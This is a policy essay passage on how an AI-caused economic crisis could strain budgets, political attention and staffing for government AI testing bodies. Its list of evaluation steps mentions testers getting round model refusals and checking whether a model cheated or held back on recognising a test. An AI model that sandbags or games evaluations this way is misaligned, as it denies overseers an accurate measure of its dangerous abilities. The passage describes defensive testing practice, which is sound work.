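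Bastani and colleagues find that automating public services faster usually makes the problem worse if the government provides more services as demand rises. When the market sector automates 5 percent of its tasks, the deficit rises by 0.83 points if public services automate nothing and by 0.92 points if they keep pace. Automation makes the services cheaper, but all the additional income goes to the owners of capital, who pay the lower tax rate, and the richer population wants more services.

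The main case is moderate. Its increase of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects population ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070, after adjusting for the difference between value added and GDP. The increase varies a lot by country. It is 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the two tax rates differ by about 7 points, and 1.43 points in Slovakia, where they differ by 29.

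Who owns the machines matters even more, as the following results for the EU show.

| Assumption about capital | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change if services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own it, and its amount can grow (main case) | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| Residents own it, but its amount cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own everything that automation adds, and pay tax on it at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
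| Foreigners own everything that automation adds, and pay tax on it where they use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The third row is a problem for Europe because the leading frontier AI companies are mostly American. If their profits leave the country before anyone taxes them, limiting public services is no longer enough to fix the budget. A European government would then have a reason to press for taxing AI companies in the countries where they sell, even if it had no concerns about safety.

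Bastani and colleagues leave out interest payments and, more importantly, unemployment. They assume that workers move to other tasks and keep paying tax, and they accept that their results probably understate the strain for this reason. If 5 percent of all wages in the EU disappeared and nobody else's income rose, governments would lose labour taxes worth roughly 1 percent of value added, or slightly less. That loss is larger than the whole increase in the main case, even before governments pay any benefits.

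Another assumption, that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy, works the other way. If governments tie these benefits to wages instead, they fall by about 1.5 percent of value added in the main case, more than enough to cancel the rise of 0.87. Automation with full employment therefore does not automatically cause fiscal strain. The strain arises if voters want the state to share in the growth but won't let it raise taxes.

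### Why the American forecasts look better

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) finds that AI would reduce US federal debt compared with the Congressional Budget Office's official forecast, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. The paper starts from that forecast, adds faster growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), and varies what happens to jobs and incomes.

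| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost and new ones created | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, labour force participation 1 point lower | The richest fifth | About 49 points lower |
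| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, labour force participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Rising inequality helps the federal budget because rich households pay a higher average tax rate. The permanent displacement scenario has twice the productivity growth but doesn't improve the budget further, because Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects only about 15 percent of the extra income if it all goes to capital. They assume it collects 25.9 percent if the richest fifth receive the extra income as both wages and capital income. At the higher rate, debt would have been 94 points lower. The same tax gap hurts European budgets.

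The job-loss scenario deserves less weight because Dynan and colleagues didn't estimate its effect on debt separately. They assumed that other workers would make up for the lost work, so GDP was the same as in the scenario with rising inequality. If output fell instead, debt would not improve as much.

Even the shared-gains result is less favorable than it looks. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP, 7 from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from extra revenue relative to GDP. Some of the spending restraint falls on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on each year and that funds agencies such as CAISSI. Dynan and colleagues assume that such spending, which came to 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025, will shrink to 4.5 percent by 2056. An agency that kept its share of this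 money might well have a larger budget than today, but the industry it oversees would have grown faster than its budget.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would allow such a decline, because discretionary spending has not trended downward relative to GDP in recent decades. They call the improvement "at least partly illusory" if politicians budget as they have in the past. Debt would still be 126 to 136 percent of GDP after thirty years, well above its present level.

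In both models, growth from AI can pay for the existing state but probably not for one that grows as fast as the economy. Neither model covers a crisis. Bastani and colleagues compare an economy before and after automation, with full employment both times, while Dynan and colleagues spread the job losses over many years and leave out AI's immediate effects. A slump that put millions of people out of work in two years would hurt the budget long before the extra growth could make up the loss.

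### Taxing something other than wages

A government could also change what it taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how tax systems should adapt as AI becomes able to do nearly all economically valuable work. The most that a government can raise by taxing labour depends on how much labour income there is. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula for this limit from their work:

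$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable labour income shrinks when the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income. It falls to 37 percent when capital receives 55 percent, and to less than 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent. No government would want to tax at the limit, but the formula shows that raising the tax rate on wages can't make up for wages disappearing.

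In the first of Korinek and Lockwood's two stages, AI displaces workers but people still do most of the consuming, and taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue. In the worked example above, a consumption tax would lose no revenue when income moved from wages to profits, provided the owners spent the money at home. If they invested it or lived abroad, the government would collect the revenue later or not at all.

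In the later stage, AI systems would produce and use up most resources, so human consumption would no longer be an adequate tax base either. The government would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. The right tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to the earlier stage because the later one appears only in the most extreme forecasts. An agency trying to survive a recession in the next few years can also limit its planning to the earlier stage.

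*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, although a constant consumption tax does not discourage people from building up capital. Raising one in a slump would also cut household spending further. The United States has no national sales tax, so Congress would need to design one first, and the money might arrive years after the layoffs.

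Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no influence on the analysis, according to an editor's note to the Brookings edition of *Public finance in the age of AI*. The conclusion doesn't look especially convenient for an AI company anyway. In *The future of tax policy*, a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept taxes on final AI services but warn against taxes on productive investment. AI companies sell these services and make these investments, so they would lose from the taxes on services but gain from the advice against taxing investment.

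### How a national deficit reaches a small agency

If an AI-caused crisis leaves the government short of money, CAISSI is unlikely to be singled out for closure, because closing it would save almost nothing. The danger comes from budget procedures that cut or freeze everything at once, even if no one has decided that AI testing is a waste of money.

The US sequester of 2013 was a procedure of this sort. Congress had failed to agree on where to save, so automatic cuts applied to most programmes it funds each year, whatever their merits. A small cut can do more damage than its size suggests. If salaries and offices take up 8 million of the centre's 10 million dollars, a 5 percent cut, or 500,000 dollars, has to come out of the other 2 million, which pays for computing time, outside specialists and new staff. The cut takes a quarter of that money. If it arrives five months into the year, when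 the centre has already spent its budget for those months, it takes more than 40 percent of what is left of it.

A shutdown cuts off funding completely but temporarily. When Congress fails to pass a budget, federal agencies without other funds have to suspend most work that doesn't protect life or property. Officials could argue that testing a model for its ability to help make biological weapons protects life, but they might not win that argument before the model is released. CAISI has only voluntary agreements with developers, so it can't make them wait. If a company allows four weeks for tests before releasing a model, a four-week shutdown could prevent the government from testing it at all.

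Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent institute, received at least 55 million dollars for AI research in fiscal 2026 and requested 73 million for 2027, partly to expand the centre. The request suggests that the large federal deficit had not deterred the institute from asking for more. But Congress often avoids a shutdown by passing a stopgap budget, which normally continues the previous year's funding and allows few new projects. If Congress passes only a series of stopgaps, the expansion can't begin.

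A freeze like this seems more likely than abolition, and it could do more harm than a single small cut. Frontier models change quickly, and testers now have to follow what AI agents do over long tasks. If the cost of testing a model properly rose by 50 percent a year, an agency with a frozen budget could test fewer than half as many models after two years, and the decline would not be visible in its budget.

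British governments can cut more selectively. In the austerity years after 2010, ministers set spending limits for each department and protected health, so other departments had to save more. If half of all spending is protected and the total has to fall by 5 percent, the other half has to fall by 10 percent. If ministers made similar cuts again, the AI Security Institute would compete for money with research grants and other programmes in its department. Ministers could easily afford to protect its budget if they wanted to.

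A crisis can also increase a regulator's budget. After the 2008 financial crash, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US financial markets, new duties and more money despite a huge deficit. Politicians blamed the crash partly on weak supervision, so they treated spending on supervisors as part of the remedy. AI testers would benefit in the same way if the public blamed AI companies for a crisis. If people blamed interest rates or foreign competition instead, politicians would have no particular reason to exempt the testers from general budget cuts.

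### Would fees or an AI tax protect oversight?

An agency doesn't have to depend on the general budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms in Britain, does the same. Faivre and Cen give another American example, the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco, which tobacco companies help fund through user fees.

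The fee would be trivial for the AI industry. Jay Obernolte proposed giving CAISSI 100 million dollars a year, ten times its present budget. Jared Bernstein puts the industry's revenue at just under 300 billion dollars, so a fee of about 33 cents per 1,000 dollars of revenue would cover that. If a bust halved revenue, the fee would have to rise to about 67 cents. The companies could presumably still afford it, although one close to bankruptcy would pay late or not at all, and the surviving companies would have to cover its share.

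Fees would help most in a slump caused by AI displacing workers, because an agency funded by fees would draw its income from the part of the economy that was doing well.

How well fees protect an agency's budget depends heavily on who controls its spending. The Financial Conduct Authority sets its own fees and keeps its budget separate from the government's. Congress still decides each year how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may spend, even though the nuclear industry pays most of the bill. A fee like the NRC's would remove the fiscal argument for a cut, because cutting the agency would save taxpayers very little, but Congress could still impose a freeze or fail to pass a budget on time. To protect CAISI from that, a law would have to let it spend its fees without a new vote each year, and Congress is usually reluctant to give up such control.

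An agency that depends on fees from six or so companies may also hesitate to do anything that would drive one of them abroad or out of business. The risk is smaller if the law sets each company's fee in advance and the company can't withhold it when it dislikes a finding, as it could with a voluntary contribution.

A tax on AI could raise far more than an oversight agency needs. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Developers usually charge customers by the token. A 10 percent tax on what customers spend would raise Obernolte's 100 million dollars from only 1 billion dollars in taxable sales. The cloud company that runs the model would independently check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, an auditor would get access to the model's internal workings.

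But Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This matters little if the tax only has to fund 100 million dollars of oversight, but it would greatly reduce the revenue from a tax meant to replace lost wage taxes, because the employers who replace staff with AI might pay nothing.

Faivre and Cen consider a wider range of taxes, on AI services, data-centre electricity, computing power or unusually high profits. They suggest that a tax to pay for oversight could be based on whatever creates the need for it, such as the computing power used to train frontier models. This seems fairer than a tax on all AI use, since a small business with a customer-service chatbot adds little to the work of a frontier testing agency. They also see a political advantage in taxes, because Congress can pass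 them through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas a minority can block most regulation.

A new tax doesn't help the agency unless the law reserves some of the revenue for it. Otherwise the money goes into the general budget, where the agency would have to compete for it with unemployment benefits in a crisis. Faivre and Cen point to California, where voters raised tobacco taxes in 2016 and part of the money went to specified public programmes, including prevention classes in schools. But if a tax on a harmful activity discourages that activity, the revenue falls. Oversight of AI could become more expensive while the taxed activity shrank, for instance if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

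A fee that rises or falls to match the agency's costs avoids this problem and would probably protect oversight better than a fixed-rate tax. Faivre and Cen add that companies might simply pay an AI tax and carry on as before, and that lobbyists could weaken it while Congress drafts it. Both objections apply to fees too, but companies have less reason to lobby against a fee of 33 cents per $1,000 than against a 10 percent tax.

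Congress would have to pass the fee law before a crisis, because afterwards rescue measures would compete for its time and the companies would plead hardship. It has not, so if a crisis came now, the American testing centre would have no independent income. The House bill to put CAISSI into law relies on annual appropriations, and the accord of September 2026 makes the companies pay only for their own teams and auditors.

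## What a crisis does to political attention

A fee on AI companies could keep AI testers paid through a crisis, but it would not give the president or Congress more time to act on the test results. Their time is scarce even in good years, and in a crisis they may have none left for the results well before the money for testing runs out.

### Why leaders get overloaded before agencies do

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005), the standard account of this problem, treats a government as an organisation that receives far more information than it can use. Committees, agencies and regulators deal with most of it. Each follows its own subject, so the government as a whole can work on hundreds of matters at once. The president, the cabinet and the full legislature can handle only a few at a time.

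An issue that needs a decision from the top therefore has to move from offices that handle many issues at once to leaders who handle them one at a time. Political scientists call this the "serial shift". Lewallen (2024) points out in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* that leaders who take up an issue also take on its advocates and the conflicts around it, which slows the process further.

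Inspectors can examine aircraft while CAISI tests a new model and a dozen subcommittees hold hearings, but the Senate normally debates one bill at a time. If a slump fills its calendar with benefit extensions, a bank rescue and a budget dispute, an AI bill has to wait, even if most senators support it. The Senate can still pass a bill in minutes if no senator objects.

Leaders also respond out of proportion to the problem. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) traces policy change to how political systems allocate attention and process information. Leaders may ignore a danger for years while the warnings pile up, then suddenly notice it and change policy a great deal at once. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.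 In all three countries, institutional friction, meaning the effort it takes to get a decision through, increases at the later stages of policymaking. A committee can easily hold a hearing on a new subject, but passing a law or changing a budget is much harder. So Congress could hold hearings about dangerous AI models throughout a recession without passing any legislation.

In the summer of 2010, for example, Congress passed a major law on the industry people blamed for the financial crisis, but a bill on an unrelated danger, climate change, failed. The House of Representatives had passed that bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions, a year earlier. The Senate had since spent most of its time on health care, the economy and the banks. On July 21, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote the rules for finance. On July 22, he signed an extension of unemployment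 benefits that had lapsed for about seven weeks while senators argued. The same day, the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the climate bill. Lack of time was not the only reason, because he also didn't have the 60 votes he needed.

The financial crisis drew political attention to the banks and away from the climate. An AI-caused crisis could draw attention to frontier AI, as the state-control argument assumes, or away from it, as the drain argument assumes.

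### Which oversight decisions need the top

Officials can do much of the work of oversight without a minister, but they usually need a minister's decision to force a developer to do something it doesn't want to do.

| Decision | Who can make it | What happens if leaders are too busy |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model under a voluntary agreement | Technical staff at CAISSI or the UK's AI Security Institute | Testing continues, as long as the developer cooperates |
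| Demand documents from a developer | European Commission officials | The demand can still go out |
| Publish a test result | Agency staff in principle; in the United States, the White House has controlled this since June 2026 | The result stays inside the government |
| Stop a release | The European Commission; in the United States no agency, so the president or Congress would have to find a way | The release goes ahead |
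| Pass a new law | The legislature | The bill waits |
| Agree a treaty | Heads of government, then usually legislatures | Talks stall if either side is busy |

Suppose that CAISSI's staff find that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the developer intends to release it in ten days. They can find this out without the president's attention, but they need someone senior to telephone the company and, if it refuses to wait, someone with the authority to overrule it. If a crisis left those officials too busy to act, the centre could fail to delay the release even though 95 percent of its work was unaffected.

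Without political backing, even European Commission officials would be very unlikely to order an American company to withdraw its main product, because the order would probably provoke a trade dispute. Treaties are more fragile, because they need the leaders of at least two countries to pay attention at the same time, and a global slump would distract them all.

Attention from political leaders can weaken oversight. The White House took an interest in CAISSI in June 2026, and the centre stopped publishing its assessments. If a recession had distracted the White House in May, the centre might have kept publishing. But once leaders have reserved a decision for themselves, distracting them no longer helps, because staff still need their permission.

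### Do economic worries push out other worries?

Leaders' attention depends partly on what voters worry about. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more afraid of one thing makes them less afraid of others. If she is right, a recession would make voters less concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and politicians could neglect those risks without losing votes. Nobody has tested this for AI, but researchers have studied it extensively for climate change, another danger that seems remote to someone who has just lost a job.

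The Great Recession seemed to confirm her idea. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, in *Business Cycle Effects on Concern about Climate Change* (2011), compared American states whose unemployment rates rose by different amounts. Where unemployment went up, people searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". In national surveys, residents of those states were also less likely to think global warming was happening and less willing to support policies against it. In California counties where unemployment rose, people were less likely to name the environment as the most important issue. Because Kahn and Kotchen compared states and counties, a national event, such as a change in news coverage, is less likely to explain the whole result.

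Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal, in *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (2012), looked at more than thirty years of American opinion polls and at evidence from Europe. They concluded that economic insecurity was the most likely cause of the sudden drop in concern about climate change after 2008, because party politics, media bias and the weather couldn't explain its timing. They predicted that concern would recover once the labour market did, and by 2016 it had recovered in the United States.

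COVID-19 was a much bigger shock. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. The answers to three did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is a very small effect. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked to choose the bigger future threat to the world, 55 percent named climate change and 33 percent COVID-19.

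But people talked about the climate much less. In a collection of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the months after March 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that in the United States, Italy and China, too, people paid less attention to climate change as they paid more to COVID-19, but did not worry about climate change less. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

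The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, however, see support for the finite pool of worry. They found that people tweeted less about climate change, and with less emotion, when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But people can tweet less about a danger and still believe in it, and the British survey suggests that they did.

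The pandemic was also an unusual economic crisis. The British government paid most of the wages of millions of people who could not work, and unemployment hardly rose before the second survey. The American results are harder to dismiss because US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020, although Congress sent most households money. A slump in which people lose their jobs and get little help might affect their worries more, as the slump after 2008 apparently did.

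Another reason to be careful with the reassuring result is that, as Evensen and colleagues suggest, climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry by 2020 because they had known about it for so long. Catastrophic risk from AI is a newer idea and fewer people have settled views on it, so public concern about it is probably closer to concern about climate change in 2008.

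The drain argument holds as long as political attention is limited. Voters may still tell pollsters that AI is dangerous, but if they write to their representatives only about unemployment, their representatives will spend their time on unemployment.

The comparison with climate change fits an investment bust better than a displacement slump. Benegal and Scruggs, in *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, attribute the effect of recessions on climate opinion to motivated reasoning: people who want the economy fixed adjust their views on the environment to suit. Cutting emissions seemed to threaten jobs, so it was convenient to doubt that emissions did much harm. In a displacement slump, restricting AI would seem to protect jobs, so people would have a motive to believe that AI was dangerous. In an investment bust, restrictions would seem to threaten the construction workers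 who build data centres and the pension funds that own AI shares. The climate precedent applies directly in that case, and companies would surely use it to argue against new safety rules.

### A crisis blamed on AI may still crowd out safety

Politicians may not treat unemployment as an AI problem even if AI causes it. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a Brookings report on AI and work, cites the political scientist John Kingdon's observation that even a very bad condition becomes a "problem" only when enough people believe that someone must change it. If voters and officials come to see AI as the cause of mass unemployment, AI will stay on the agenda.

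But AI may stay on the political agenda as a question of jobs, taxes and benefits. In Congress, these matters go to different committees from model testing, and those committees need different facts. A labour committee needs to know how many accountants have lost their jobs and how long their benefits will last, not whether a model can hide its mistakes from its developers. If Senate leaders then set aside one week for AI, they will probably spend it on a bill that helps the unemployed, and senators can tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI.

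The economists' statement "We Must Act Now" suggests how such a debate might sound. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on July 13 with more than 200 signatures, including those of sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reprints the full three-paragraph text and reports that it soon had nearly 2,000 signatories. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right.

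The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The only specific risk it names is "large-scale job displacement". It doesn't mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or systems that escape human control. The omission may not mean much, since economists were writing about the economy, and Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. But the statement was probably the year's most prominent appeal by economists, and a politician could satisfy most of it without considering whether a model was dangerous.

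John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected even to this vague wording, saying that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, one of the Nobel laureates who signed, replied that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so AI needs a change of direction. They disagree about whether governments should influence what AI is for. A government could follow either economist's advice on jobs whether or not it checked the most capable systems for dangers such as the ability to help terrorists.

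### Jobs and safety in the politics of 2026

Polls show the same emphasis on jobs. Brookings, drawing on Pew, Gallup and others, finds that about three-quarters of American adults fear that AI will eliminate jobs, and that this fear has often outranked worries about product safety and national security. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a panel in March that she had been urging governors to prepare for AI. She said they were willing to help but asked her not to use the word because their constituents hated it so much (Hoover Institution, 2026).

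Yet few voters raise the subject themselves. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, reports that AI had not reached the top 20 issues in one large survey, although it was rising faster than any other. When a Fox News poll in April let people answer in their own words, at most 1 percent named AI as the most important issue. Much as in the climate research, many people worry about AI when asked but pay it little attention.

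The essay forecasts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. It admits that the figure is arbitrary and bases it on how rising unemployment has cost presidents' parties votes in the past. Starting from November's 4.0 percent, unemployment would have to reach about 6 percent. Anthropic's middle scenario falls well short of that level, while its extreme scenario and Citrini's story go far beyond it.

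Brookings describes AI's effect on work as barely on the federal agenda before 2026. By June of that year, candidates, scholars and companies were promoting better unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use, public wealth funds and a tax code that favours hiring over automation. Brookings attributes the sudden growth in proposals to public anxiety and election-year competition. The economy was strong at the time, so politicians did not need a crisis to take up the issue.

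Few of these ideas became law, as one would expect if friction grows at the later stages. Brookings found Washington mostly at an impasse over jobs, and the laws that did pass came from the states:

- Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals in 2025.
- California required human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as those on health insurance, in 2024, and politically diverse states have followed it.
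- Other states have considered bills to make employers disclose AI-related layoffs or to tax companies that replace workers, but most of these were still pending in June.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found that three years of AI bills in state legislatures dealt mostly with near-term matters such as child safety and schools. The bills on labour mainly limited how employers could monitor workers or use software to decide whom to hire and fire. None addressed the mass displacement that AI companies warn about.

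The most important state law on catastrophic risk was probably California's SB 53 of 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report serious safety incidents. In Washington, the president's order on AI security, the committee vote on the CAISSI bill and the accord on audits all came between June and September, while most proposals on jobs were stalled.

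Rising attention to jobs did not push safety off the agenda in 2026. If anything, the federal government did more about security than about employment, even though voters ranked employment higher. Specialists in the White House and on one committee could work on security while others argued about jobs, as Jones and Baumgartner would expect in normal times. But unemployment was low. If 10 percent of the workforce had been looking for jobs, the same White House staff would have had many other demands on their time.

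### Could anger about jobs help to pass safety laws?

A more hopeful view is that people who fear for their jobs and people who fear a catastrophe want much the same thing. Both distrust the companies and would like them to slow down. Few voters have strong feelings about model evaluations, but millions could be angry about losing their jobs, so the safety camp would gain far more support than it could find alone.

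Some evidence suggests that fear of what AI does to wages could make people more willing to believe other bad things about it. Sisco and colleagues found that worry about COVID-19 and climate change tended to rise together, and not simply because people thought the two were related. Some laws already address both kinds of concern. Brookings notes that several of the state rules that keep humans in charge also slow automation, though lawmakers wrote them mainly to protect consumers.

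*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that a real backlash would produce demands for bans on AI in particular industries, far heavier taxes, and perhaps a forced restructuring of the largest AI companies. Calls to halt data centre construction were already growing in the spring. A halt would slow the training of frontier models whatever its supporters' motives, and could lengthen the alignment window.

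The two groups want to slow down different things. People afraid of losing their jobs want to stop employers from using AI, while people afraid of a catastrophe also worry about what a developer does with a model inside its own laboratory before anyone else can use it. Brookings wants to put "brakes" on the automation of work without undermining the development of the technology. A company could follow such rules and still train a far more dangerous model every year.

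Anthropic (2026) goes a little further in its *Economic Policy Framework*. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, the company would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement, provided they applied to every firm. These rules, too, concern how fast AI replaces workers. Anthropic also has an interest in rules that do not single it out.

Giving the public a financial stake in AI could also split the coalition between the unemployed and people worried about catastrophe. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American that could hold shares in AI companies, and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund. If such accounts grew large enough to matter to voters, a safety rule that lowered AI share prices would cost every voter money. The unemployed might accept such an arrangement, and the people worried about catastrophe would then lose them as allies.

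A coalition with labour could also drive away some of AI safety's present supporters. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* finds that both parties' voters favour AI regulation in general, but that Democrats want much more government intervention on economic questions than Republicans do. The CAISSI bill passed its committee unanimously partly because it creates a testing centre and is neutral on taxes and layoffs. Adding a tax on automation would probably end that unanimous support.

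The coalition looks most useful for measures that both sides need, especially those that gather information. Anthropic wants AI developers, itself included, to report how customers use their systems and what happens to workers, and it wants a small government unit to track AI's effects on the economy. A law that required this reporting could also require developers to report dangerous capabilities, with little extra debate. Without such a clause, the government would learn how businesses use a model but not whether it can do something dangerous, such as hack a bank.

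### Policies that don't need a vote

Congress could have more attention for other issues during a slump if it decided in advance how to respond. The United States has had a programme since 1970 that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. Anthropic points out that the programme's triggers can work late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions too. The seven-week dispute of 2010 was over one of these extensions.

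Anthropic proposes making the extension of unemployment benefits automatic and uniform across the states. For example, a law could add 13 weeks of benefits once national unemployment had stayed above 6 percent for three months, and another 13 weeks above 8 percent. When either condition was met, the Labor Department would tell the states to keep paying, without Congress having to act. This would free Senate time for other work, which might or might not include AI.

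*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests similar triggers for AI companies, which would agree now to share profits and compensate workers if job losses reached a certain level. These are harder to write than triggers for benefits. A benefit rule based on the unemployment rate works whatever caused the unemployment, but a company that has to pay for job losses due to AI will dispute how many of them AI caused. At the Hoover panel, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, called for a "state-dependent response thought out ahead of time", while other participants worried that official statistics would arrive too late to guide such a response.

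Automatic benefits also depend on offices that can pay them. During the pandemic, old computer systems in many states could not handle the number of claims, and some states took months to carry out emergency extensions. If that happened again, legislators would be busy with angry calls from constituents who had not been paid, so making benefits automatic would have saved them little time.

Automatic payments take up less of Congress's attention but cost money, since they keep rising with unemployment unless Congress votes to stop them. They also suit a temporary slump better than a permanent fall in the demand for human work. If the jobs did not come back after 26 extra weeks of payments, Congress would have to decide whether to support people indefinitely, which could take far more of its time than another extension.

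Congress could write the same kind of rule for oversight. At present, if nobody in the White House has time to consider a test result, CAISI doesn't publish it. A law could require the centre to publish within 30 days a summary that left out anything useful to an attacker, unless the Commerce Secretary objected in writing. The public would then learn what the testers had found even if officials were distracted.

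## Who does the technical work, and how a crisis moves them

A law could require CAISSI to publish what its testers find, but the centre would still need testers skilled enough to find problems. Governments employ very few such people, and an economic crisis could drive them away or bring in more.

### The skills and the pay

If officials want to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network on its own, the work goes roughly like this.

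1. A security engineer builds a copy of such a network, with the kinds of weakness a real attacker might find, and seals it off from the internet.
2. A machine-learning engineer writes the software that lets the model run commands, use tools and keep notes. If this software is poor, a dangerous model will look harmless.
3. Someone finds a way round the model's refusals, or persuades the developer to supply a version without safeguards.
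4. A statistician decides how many attempts the model should get. If it succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.
5. Testers read the record of each attempt to see whether the model solved the task, cheated, or held back because it recognised a test.
6. Someone who knows how real attacks work, often with a security clearance, judges what the result means outside the laboratory.

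Testing whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons requires biologists rather than network specialists, so an agency can't simply move its staff from testing for one danger to testing for another.

The American centre probably has a few dozen staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its British counterpart at more than three times the size. The American centre's staff are good and include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. When its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). She was praising her own staff, but if she was right, the government has no equally skilled group to draw on when they leave. In a unit this small, three people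 might do all the biological testing, and one resignation would remove a third of them.

The difference in size may already affect the results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that British testers found but none that the American centre found. This is a crude measure, since the American centre may have shared its findings privately.

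Governments find it hard to recruit and keep testers because AI companies pay much more. The standard US federal pay scale stops at 197,200 dollars a year in 2026, however rare the skill. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about 145,000 pounds, which is generous for the civil service. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs with salaries of 300,000 to 500,000 dollars, excluding shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about 1.5 million dollars per employee.

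People who take the government job anyway presumably want something other than money, such as access to rival companies' unreleased models or influence over what the government does about those models. They could lose that influence in a crisis even if their salaries weren't cut.

### How a government loses its testers

A hiring freeze is the mildest way to cut staff because nobody is dismissed, but under a freeze, a 40-person unit that loses a fifth of its staff each year would still shrink to about 26 people after two years.

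The United States took harsher measures in 2025. The administration offered federal employees paid leave if they agreed to resign, required agencies to identify recent hires to dismiss, ordered preparations for layoffs, and restricted hiring, according to *Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 major agencies that year. beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* puts the number hired at about 127,000, or one for every three who left.

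Technical staff were much worse off. Between January 20 and the end of 2025, 19,519 people left computing, data science and related jobs, for a net loss of 17,228, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*. Agencies therefore hired only about 2,300, roughly one for every eight or nine who left. Most of these people ran computer systems and could not have tested a frontier model, but the few who could were subject to the same rules.

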